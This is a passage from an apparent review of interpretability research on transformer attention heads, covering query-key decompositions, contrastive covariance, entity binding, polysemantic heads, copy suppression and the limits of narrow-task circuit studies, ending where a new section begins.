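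To estimate how far singular vectors tilt away from features in practice, Franco and colleagues measured how unevenly SAE features spread in GPT-2 and gave the toy network similarly uneven features. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. When the head had to match more features than it had dimensions, some features shared directions, but most singular vectors still lined up with a feature.

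The true features of a real model are unknown, so the paper tests a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features, a head that attends because of a few features should have a score made up of a few terms. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the paper splits into terms the *relative attention*, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. It tests heads from the name task in Pythia-160M, a small open model with copies saved throughout training. As training went on, progressively fewer terms dominated the relative attention.

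When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the trend disappeared, which answers the objection about short lists. By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the relative attention, though in some heads it was never concentrated in a few terms. The paper also leaves open the possibility that some singular vectors in real models follow directions that many features share, and so don't represent any particular feature.

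The largest contributions often came from the *smallest* singular values. A pair of singular vectors with a large singular value contributes little if the model's representations of text rarely have a large component along it. Describing a head only by its strongest singular vectors can therefore miss large contributions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) proposes this kind of description. It treats each pair as a lock and key that controls whether information passes, and has a language model label the top pairs.

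### Signals in readable form

The tracing method ACC++ builds on these decompositions. It grew out of *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, in which Franco and Crovella (2025) asked which earlier components a head needed in order to attend where it did, and how small a subspace those components had to write into. The 2025 method chose the components and the subspace separately, whereas ACC++ chooses them as pairs, and most of its signals use a single singular vector.

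Rotary embeddings give a head a different query-key matrix for every distance between tokens, which seems to rule out a single decomposition per head. Franco and colleagues avoid this by moving the rotation into the residual stream vectors. If $W_Q$ has full rank, any rotated query is also the ordinary query of some other residual stream vector, so one can substitute that vector and leave $W_{QK}$ unchanged. Each head then has one decomposition for all distances, though the distance still affects how far the substituted vector extends along each direction.

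They also tested whether the signals make sense to a reader. For every signal traced on 100 name prompts, a language model wrote a short description based on the token pairs where the signal was strongest. A language model judge then decided which pairs from a mix of strong and random examples fit the description. A signal passed if the judge accepted the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones.

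| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of the judge | Signals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

In earlier work, SAE features had a median accuracy of 0.76 under the same procedure. That is a modest advantage for SAEs, considering that they are trained to separate features and the singular vectors were not trained to be readable. But the test is a low bar, and more than two thirds of the signals in the largest of the three models failed it.

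Agreement with a different method is the best evidence that the readable signals are right. In GPT-2 small, circuits for the name task fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and an S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the last word. When the correct name comes first, the same name mover relies on vaguer signals about sentence structure. Ge and colleagues, who used SAE features, had also found that the name movers attend through a feature for something following "and" when the correct name comes second. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names.

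A single head can also use different singular vectors for different jobs. *Beyond Components* (2025) learned a mask over the singular vectors of GPT-2's heads and found separate query-key directions for separate functions within one name-mover head. The ACC++ paper found that a multilingual model used the same heads for the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but partly different signals. Closely related languages shared more signals.

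### Contrastive covariance

An analyst using singular vectors gets a set of directions and then has to work out what they represent. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead choose a property first, such as "is the kind of thing the question asks for", and then find the subspace in which a head matches queries and keys on that property.

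For each query $q$, the method needs a key $k$ that matches the query in the chosen property and a key that doesn't, with everything else about the two keys the same. Averaging the product $q k^{\top}$ over many matching pairs gives the *positive covariance*, and averaging over the others gives the *negative covariance*:

$$C^{+} = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}], \qquad C^{-} = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}], \qquad \Delta C = C^{+} - C^{-}$$

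Each is a square matrix with as many rows as a query has entries. (They are not covariances in the strict sense, because Lee and colleagues don't subtract the averages of $q$ and $k$ first.)

The difference isolates the chosen property for the following reason. Suppose two properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$, determine every query and key, so that

$$q = W_Q(B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2), \qquad k = W_K(A_1 z_1' + A_2 z_2')$$

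The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the residual stream stores each property, and the primes mark the key's values. Multiplying out $q k^{\top}$ gives four terms. The two that mix $z_1$ with $z_2$ average to zero if the properties are independent and centred on zero. The term with $z_2$ and $z_2'$ is the same in both covariances, because the two keys have the same $z_2'$, so it cancels. Only the term for the chosen property is left:

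$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1 \left(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]\right) A_1^{\top} W_K^{\top}$$

Lee and colleagues then take the SVD of $\Delta C$ and count how many singular values are needed to account for 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values. They treat that count as the number of dimensions the head uses for the property. The corresponding singular vectors span the query and key subspaces.

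The result depends on how the pairs are chosen. Suppose queries and keys have two entries, each 1 or −1, the first for category and the second for place in the list. If the categories always agree in the matching pairs and always differ in the others, the diagonal entry for category is 1 in $C^{+}$ and −1 in $C^{-}$. If place agrees more often than not, equally in both sets, its entry might be 0.4 in both. The difference is then 2 for category and 0 for place, as it should be. But if place agrees this often in the matching pairs and only half the time in the others, its difference is 0.4. The category subspace would then appear to have two dimensions, one of them unrelated to category.

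### Recovery in a toy model, and its limit

Lee and colleagues checked the method on single attention heads that they trained themselves, so they knew the right answer. Each of 16 positions held a label and two hidden properties, and a final vector held the two properties of one of those positions, stored along different directions. To output the right label, the head had to find the position whose properties matched those in the final vector.

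The method recovered the number of dimensions of both properties as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. For a property with three yes-or-no parts, the projected keys formed the eight corners of a cube, and the queries landed on the corresponding corners. When the researchers swapped the keys' coordinates in both subspaces between the correct position and another one, all the attention moved to the other position. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

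When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method reported the wrong numbers. The softmax probably makes this overlap tolerable, because errors in the scores of positions that would get low attention anyway do little harm. Even without overlap, when a property had several independent parts, the head matched each part separately, although the researchers had defined them as one feature.

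### Heads that filter a list

The first test on real language models was on *filter heads*, described in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). When a prompt contains a list of items followed by a request to find the fruit, some heads in the middle layers of Llama-70B attend from the last token to the fruit.

Sen Sharma and colleagues copied these heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. When the researchers did this for 79 heads at once, less than 2% of the model's heads, the model chose the fruit over the vehicle and the other items in 86% of cases. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. So the query encodes the criterion for choosing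 an item, and the keys encode what each item is.

The same 79 heads worked nearly as well for finding people by profession (84%), less well for landmarks by country (58%) and people by nationality (50%), and hardly at all for words that rhyme (4%). Forcing these heads to attend only to the first token reduced the model's accuracy on the original task from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. The 79 heads seem to filter by meaning, and the model depends heavily on them when it has to pick an item.

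They matter much less when the question comes before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that qualify. Sen Sharma and colleagues made the model choose a wrong item by planting such a mark on it. This may explain the conflicting results on multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on "correct answer" features when the question came first, whereas some Llama 3 models answered well when the options came first and no such mark was possible. A model with both strategies could use either, depending on the order.

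Lee and colleagues looked for the subspaces behind this behaviour in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, using 2,000 prompts and the three heads that filtered most clearly. They treated items of the requested kind as the matching keys and the remaining items as the other keys. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), $\Delta C$ had rank 1, meaning one direction in the query and one in the key.

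The rank of 1 is less surprising than it seems, because all the queries for one category serve the same purpose and are probably similar. If they were identical, $\Delta C$ would be the outer product of that query and the difference between the average matching key and the average other key, and an outer product always has rank 1. The geometry and the interventions are stronger evidence. Queries and keys of the same category lined up when projected onto the five directions together. In 1,000 new prompts, swapping two items' coordinates in this five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention from one item to the other, such as from the fruit to the animal, and far more than swapping coordinates in a random five-dimensional subspace did. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads also use something that the five categories don't capture.

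### Binding entities together

*Entity binding* means keeping track of which things go together, such as who loves what in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The lookback experiments of Prakash and colleagues suggested that a model does this by position. If the question is about Ann, the model identifies the second pair and retrieves the answer from it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) show in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this works only for short lists, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms.

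In the *lexical* mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find its partner, so "pie" leads to "Ann" because the two appeared together. In the *reflexive* mechanism, an earlier step identifies the answer and leaves a pointer to it, which a later head follows to the word. The reflexive mechanism helps when the answer comes before the word in the question, because a position can read only from earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", nothing at "Tim" can record "tea", so a later query for "tea" has nothing to match there.

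To separate the three, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the residual stream vector at the last token from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other one paired Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asked what Ann loves. Each mechanism predicts a different answer after the copy:

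| Mechanism | What the copied vector points to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| (No effect) | | tea |

With lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B followed the positional prediction when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the prediction matched only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were entities near the indicated position. There the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

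Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressed this as a formula that gives each candidate a score from three parts. The positional part is a bell curve around the indicated position, wider when that position is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive parts each add a bonus to one candidate. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's. Always choosing the indicated position scored 0.44, worse than giving all candidates equal probability, which scored 0.50. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

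These experiments replace the whole vector at the last token, so they show what information the model uses but not where a head represents it. Lee and colleagues applied contrastive covariance to locate it, using prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of them. They chose nine heads in Llama that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

For position, which they call *order-ID*, the matching key was the box whose place in the list matched that of the queried object, and the other boxes were the non-matching keys. They kept the queried word the same in all prompts and shuffled the order, so that the word couldn't account for a match. For the lexical mechanism, they copied each prompt, put a different object in the same box, and asked about that object, so that the two versions differed only in the word and not in position.

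The order-ID subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the lexical one nine or ten. These numbers stopped growing once the prompts contained enough objects. It makes sense that position needs fewer dimensions than a whole vocabulary of objects. A simpler method, which finds the directions in which queries and keys vary most, also picked up order-ID, but it did not show how many dimensions order-ID has or where the lexical information is.

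Swapping two boxes' coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping them in both subspaces moved most of it, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The questions ask for the last item in each group, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues would expect the two mechanisms that Lee and colleagues tested to matter most.

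### How much of a score the subspaces cover

An attention score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into a sum of parts also splits the score. Lee and colleagues projected the query onto the order-ID subspace, then projected the remainder onto the lexical subspace. They took the dot product of each key with the two projections and with what was left, which gave every score an order-ID part, a lexical part and an unexplained part. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards order-ID because that projection comes first.

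They illustrate the result with one prompt, in which part of each score came from neither subspace, so the typical size of this unexplained part is unknown. The lexical part was larger than the order-ID part, perhaps only because its subspace has more dimensions. Splitting the scores also revealed errors that are not visible in the attention pattern. The head gave one wrong box some score for its position and another some score for its word, and the right box got the most attention only because its total score was higher.

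An explicit remainder is useful because it shows how much an explanation leaves out. The error terms in QK attribution are similar, but they mix what the SAE missed with what the head ignores. The remainder here contains only parts of the query that the head multiplies with keys.

### Choosing between weights, examples and dictionaries

Contrastive pairs can reveal only the property they were built to isolate. An analyst who suspected that the "Aunt Sally" heads prefer recent names would build pairs for recency, and could find a subspace for it without learning that the heads also respond to the names of aunts. The analyst could tell from the remainder that something was missing, but not what. Lee and colleagues name this as a limitation and would like a version that needs no human labels. They expect this to be difficult because the number of dimensions varies between properties, and because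 two subspaces might both make a head attend to the same token, making them hard to distinguish.

Singular vectors require no prior hypothesis, and one run of the model is enough to find the ones that matter on a prompt. But the decomposition always returns orthogonal directions, even if the head's features aren't orthogonal, and the language model that labels the directions afterwards often fails to describe them.

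Dictionaries have their own faults, including occlusion and over-splitting, which came up in the discussion of QK attribution. Franco and colleagues add that SAEs take a lot of compute to train and learn only from activations, so nothing in their training favours the directions that a particular head reads. An SAE can use many features for properties that a head ignores and merge two properties that the head distinguishes.

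The choice of method depends mostly on how many properties a head tracks. When the toy head had to store more than it had room for, contrastive covariance miscounted dimensions and singular vectors began to share features. Dictionaries were designed for that case, since they can have far more features than dimensions. If most heads match only a few properties, as the concentrated scores in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest, the decompositions that need less compute may be good enough. The evidence comes mainly from small models and a single task, though. The share of readable signals falls from GPT-2 to Gemma, which may mean that heads in larger models are more crowded, or only that the signals in Gemma are harder to describe in a phrase.

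These methods all examine one head at a time, but a layer can spread one behaviour over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a whole layer's weights into learned components that can each span several heads. In the attention layer it studied most closely, the components were interpretable and usually spanned several heads, even for behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token.

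## Describing a head over all text

Researchers usually name heads individually, with names such as "previous-token head", "induction head" and "name mover", even though one behaviour can span several heads. People also use the same name for claims of different strength. For example, *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a behavioural definition of "induction head" from a mechanistic one. The behavioural definition covers any head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The mechanistic definition also requires the head to do this by reading what a previous-token head wrote. That mechanism is the simplest way to produce the behaviour, but other combinations of heads can produce it too.

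Neither definition covers what the head does on text where nothing repeats. Readers told that a head is an "induction head" will probably assume that it mainly does induction, but checking this requires surveying its behavior on ordinary text.

### How to survey a head

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to survey the behavior of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and released a version for open models. An analyst usually starts with a score computed for every head. One example is the *induction score*, the average weight that a head gives, in ordinary text, to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a head gives weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three such cases, its score is 0.6. The score is good for finding candidates, but it doesn't measure what the head does elsewhere, and it counts only exact repeats.

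Next, the analyst reads examples in HeadVis, which displays texts where the head attends strongly to some token. Hovering over a token shows where it attends. For any pair of tokens, the tool can also break the attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

The third step is to look for clusters. HeadVis takes the token pairs for which the head writes the most and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to their queries, keys and outputs. If the vectors form separate clusters along these directions, the head may have several behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat the clusters only as a source of hypotheses. Two clusters can be far apart in a direction that hardly affects the score, and two behaviours can differ only in directions that the plot leaves out.

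### Induction on rhymes

One head with a strong induction pattern also attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The query feature that contributed most represented an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. As in any induction head, the OV circuit copied the line break and made another one more likely. The head differs from literal induction only in its QK circuit, which matches on sound instead of on the token.

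Luger and colleagues found other heads that match a word with its translation, its opposite, or a related kinship term, such as "aunt" with "uncle". They call all of this *fuzzy induction*, and it is more common in middle layers than in early ones. In the version of the "Aunt Sally" text that also mentions "Uncle Bob", a kinship-matching induction head could attend from the last "Aunt" to "Bob", which a literal induction head would not do.

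Literal induction heads differ too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compares two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. On random repeated tokens, head 5 had an induction score of about 0.7 even when only one token matched. Head 1 scored below 0.3 in that case and above 0.7 once two or more tokens in a row matched. The researchers then replaced one token in real text that had a longer match, so that only a single token still matched. Head 1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43. This difference partly explains why a model has several induction heads that look redundant.

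### Years, long words and line breaks

Earlier work at Anthropic studied an early-layer head in Haiku that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track line width. Luger and colleagues looked at the same head on ordinary text and found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words such as "interpretability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours covered most of the examples and formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs.

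A head with several unrelated behaviours is *polysemantic*. The evidence here is good, but a more direct test would be to build three heads that each have one of the behaviours and check whether together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues describe this test but did not run it.

They then looked at the years more closely. On single examples, the feature pairs joined "the current token is 1" in the key to a feature for the three-digit ending in the query. Nothing in these pairs suggested that some years would be exceptions. But when they tried a series of years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Attributions explain a score an analyst has chosen, and people choose scores where the head attends, so even a long list of these explanations may not show where the behaviour stops.

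A polysemantic MLP neuron writes along one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish the unrelated things it responds to. A polysemantic head can write along many directions, so it can put its output for years in one direction and its output for long words in another, and later layers can distinguish them without other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head does this or shares its behaviours with other heads.

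### How many heads have several roles?

Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of all its heads placed end to end, so each feature's direction has one piece per head. The length of a piece indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For each head, they read the ten features to which it contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

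They checked one case without the SAE. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to continue the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. On texts made up for each task, removing this head raised the model's loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

The 90% is less certain than this example because it depends on one person's judgement of whether ten features belong together. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a more abstract pattern that unites the features. For example, a rhyme feature and a translation feature look unrelated unless the person judging them thinks of fuzzy induction.

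Singular vectors gave similar results in a newer model, Llama 3.2-1B. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* had a language model label the strongest singular vectors of every head. One head in layer 11 had a pair that matched words about festivals in the query with months and holidays in the key, so that "pumpkin" attended to an earlier "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head involved places, as in "from [place]". The researchers conclude that giving each head a single name based on the task that led someone to it hides this variety. They also warn against relying on the labels' high scores, because other work has found that the same labelling procedure produces plausible explanations for random features. The singular-value test is therefore better evidence of what the Halloween pair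 does than its label is.

### One broad behaviour or many narrow ones

In the multiple-choice prompts, certain Haiku heads found the right option by matching "correct answer" features. Luger and colleagues took one of these heads and looked at the ordinary texts where it was most active. None was a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising because such questions are rare. The attention patterns were hard to read, and PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

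The feature pairs were more helpful. In a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, the key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce that kind of content. Each time, the OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token. But the examples shared no features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head could have one behaviour with many instances, or many behaviours that happen to look alike.

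To decide between these, Luger and colleagues tested which features the head can distinguish. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. This multiplication can map features that are orthogonal in the residual stream to the same point. For example, a matrix that adds the first two entries of a vector maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. The features closest to "correct answer" after the multiplication were other ways of marking relevant content, and most were not about multiple choice. For the line-width head, by contrast, the nearest neighbours of the year features were all about years.

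This is a reasonable argument for a single behaviour, because if two features give nearly the same key, the head treats them the same way. Luger and colleagues call it their best guess and say they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description precise enough to be proved wrong. "Attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant" fits almost any attention after the fact. An example of a more precise description is "attends from the last three digits of a year to the 1", which the sweep over years could partly refute.

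### An odd one out that is hard to see

One head discussed earlier suppresses cities of the same country. The tokens it attended from and to most were places, with some people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues therefore suspected that the head avoids attending between things that belong together, and tested this by typing in sentences. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played there.

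The sentences about five cities, one of them foreign, confirmed the guess. The head's own weights create the effect. A country and its own cities have a positive cosine similarity (0.17) in the residual stream, but the similarity between the country's query and the cities' keys is negative.

In ordinary text, the pattern was hard to find. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region. In one especially puzzling example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The feature pairs revealed a reason that could not be seen from the tokens alone. A Zambia feature was active at "a" because an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the feature there.

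Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, cut it to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, which is a fairer comparison for Zambia. A typical replacement produces most of the drop from 0.87, so something specific to Ivory Coast also raised the score, and suppression accounts for the difference between 0.27 and 0.08. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

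### Copy suppression, tested on ordinary text

Years earlier, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave a quantified description of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. In this account, earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head attends back to that earlier "love", and its output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

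They first looked at the completions in a large sample of web text where removing the head hurt the model most, and found all three steps in 80% of a sample of these. They then checked the weights and found that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. To test the QK circuit, they used the direction that represents a prediction of some token as the query, and the representations of all tokens after the first MLP layer as the keys. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself got the highest score. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead, so the head responds to what the model is about to output.

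The last test removed everything from the head except the described behaviour. McDougall and colleagues kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with an average. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They compared the damage with that of replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

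$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{description only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the change. For example, if removing the head gives a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only the described part gives 0.023, the description accounts for 77% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9%. Restricting only the attended tokens preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%.

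The 95.2% overstates how well the description explains the head's attention. The test selects which tokens may contribute, but the remaining tokens keep the real head's attention weights, so the description doesn't have to predict whether the head puts a weight of 0.1 or 0.6 on "love". McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when, or how strongly, copy suppression occurs. They recovered less of the effect when they instead limited the query to the directions for predicted tokens, which comes closer to testing the mechanism itself.

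Still, the description changed how researchers understood earlier results. In the "Mary and John" circuit, Wang and colleagues had found heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and other work had found heads that do the same to the obvious continuation of a repeated sequence. These heads seem to hurt performance on those tasks, where the right answer is always a copy. But naive copying is often wrong on ordinary text, and the head lowers the loss overall. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for instance, it lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", which favours "passwords".

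Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that occurs when researchers remove the name movers. Without a strong prediction of "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair on that task to two such heads. The backup heads work differently, and the predicted-token direction explains little about them.

### Rules extracted from the weights

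McDougall's team needed a good guess about the head before they could test it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, a Princeton study from October 2025, tries to produce the descriptions automatically. The researchers trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and looked for the conditions that make each output feature active, written in terms of features at the head's input. They distinguish three kinds of rule:

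- A *skip-gram rule* activates the feature when a pattern is present. After a Canadian city and then "speaks", the feature for "English" becomes active.
- An *absence rule* blocks it. If the city is Montreal, "English" should not follow.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often something occurs, or on whether one thing occurs more often than another.

Absence rules arise because positions compete for attention. Suppose a head gives "Vancouver" a score of 2 and ten other tokens a score of 0. "Vancouver" then gets a weight of 0.42, and its value promotes "English". If the text also mentions "Montreal", with a score of 4 and a value that does not promote "English", the weight on "Vancouver" falls to 0.10. A counting rule can use the first token as a default. Ignoring other tokens, suppose the first token scores 2 and each "games" scores 0. One, two and four mentions of "games" then get 0.12,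 0.21 and 0.35 of the attention in total. The study found a feature in the first layer that is more active when "games" appears several times.

An input dictionary of 24,576 features has about 604 million pairs, so the researchers considered only 10,000 for each output feature. They chose the 100 key features whose values promote the output feature most, and for each of those, the 100 query features that attend to it most. They ranked these pairs either from the weights alone or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts. The rule for an output feature lists the top pairs and predicts that the feature will be active if the text contains any of them.

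About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Sometimes a single rule described most of a feature's behavior, as with a first-layer feature for "If … then". Using texts to rank the rules found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false alarms. Accuracy fell in later layers, where the rules also had to be longer.

The test was easy because, for each feature, the researchers compared the texts where it was most active with random texts where it was inactive. As they acknowledge, random texts seldom closely resemble the active ones, and absence rules are about the inactive texts that do. If a rule omits the exception for Montreal, the test will almost never include a text that exposes the omission.

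Real text can contain distracting tokens that make a feature less active. For example, one first-layer feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The head scores "twitter" higher than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), and the value of "twitter" slightly lowers the feature's activation. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained a distracting token like this, and the output feature was less active in them. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting token to the start of a text, the activation fell further with each copy.

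It is less clear how many features have such an exception. The researchers put the share in the first layer at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Elsewhere they say that a majority of features have a distractor, with more in later layers. Their check is also rough, because it covers only each feature's strongest pair. Whatever the share, someone who reads only the texts where a feature is most active will never see a distractor, because a distractor keeps the feature from being strongly active.

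Adding more pairs wouldn't fill all the gaps in the rules. Each rule uses one feature per token, but a score can depend on several pairs at once, for example one pair for "If … then" and another that lowers the score when the two words are far apart. The shortcut also assumes that the features that attract attention to a token determine the head's output, but in a head that copies an adjective's meaning from the previous token, attention would depend on position and the output on meaning. Finally, rules in later layers refer to features that need their own rules, and there are no rules for the MLP layers in between.

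### What a narrow task can establish

Most circuits in the literature come from prompts designed around one task. Such a study can show that certain heads are necessary on those prompts and that a small set of heads is nearly sufficient, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task. Researchers disagree about whether it also shows what those heads do in general.

A defender of the 2021 framework recalls studying how language models do arithmetic, in Anthropic's early days, by examining them only on arithmetic expressions. Interesting patterns appeared at once, but on the full range of training text, all the components that seemed to belong to arithmetic were doing other things, and often mainly other things. Removing a head may not identify its function either. Kadem and Zheng point out that if the head is polysemantic, the damage shows that it matters but not which function it serves.

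People who favour narrow tasks can fairly reply that the evidence for induction heads also came from special text, such as repeated random tokens. The defender of induction heads answered that, in an informal check of many random examples, these heads do seem to perform mostly induction. The defender added that a head with one dominant role is good enough for circuit analysis because its other roles interfere only slightly. On this view, a narrow study is safe if it isolates the head's main behaviour, and we can establish that only by examining ordinary text.

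In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how specific circuits are to their tasks. They extracted circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. The circuits were consistent within a task. With one of the two extraction methods, a typical prompt's circuit shared about 89% of its components with the circuit for the whole task. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits. With the second method, the difference was 5.4 points. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, it was 27 to 29 points, but those circuits changed from prompt to prompt.

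The result is weaker evidence about attention heads than it first appears, because MLP layers made up much of these circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 17 components common to all six tasks were heads. One of these was an attention sink, and the other two attended to whatever tokens the task made relevant. More worryingly, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

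A circuit can also reproduce the model's behaviour and still merge two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition, remembering which object is in which box, and an equal mixture of the two. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
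|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Almost all the mixed circuit's connections came from one or the other of the two separate circuits, although it looks like one mechanism for both tasks if judged only by its faithfulness. The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example with a different sentence structure or a longer list, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. It worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For the boxes task in one model, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits the evidence that models use different mechanisms for the ends and the middle of a list.

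Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted separate circuits for inputs from different frequency bands and found that they differed in structure but not in function. The same procedure did detect a difference in a model trained to use two separate rules, so the negative result is not just due to an insensitive method. Comparing lists of heads is therefore a poor way to tell whether two circuits work alike, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts is better.

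Narrow studies can also find a real cause but describe it wrongly. On the name task, Wang and colleagues found that a position signal determines which name the name movers avoid. Using SAE features, Kissane and colleagues found that this signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". When they changed all the names and moved them with filler text, but kept their order around "and", 93% of the model's preference for the right name survived. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% survived. In the original prompts, the names' positions and their order around "and" always varied together, so experiments on those prompts alone could not have distinguished the two.

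Testing on all text can also miss rare behavior. The 76.9% for copy suppression is an average over web text, and something a head does once in a million tokens barely changes that average. The framework's defenders want explanations that hold on unusual inputs, because they care whether a model will be safe in situations unlike its training. For that purpose, a description that does well on average still needs tests on inputs chosen to break it, such as the sweep over years that found the limit at 1986.

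## Learned units that replace the attention layer

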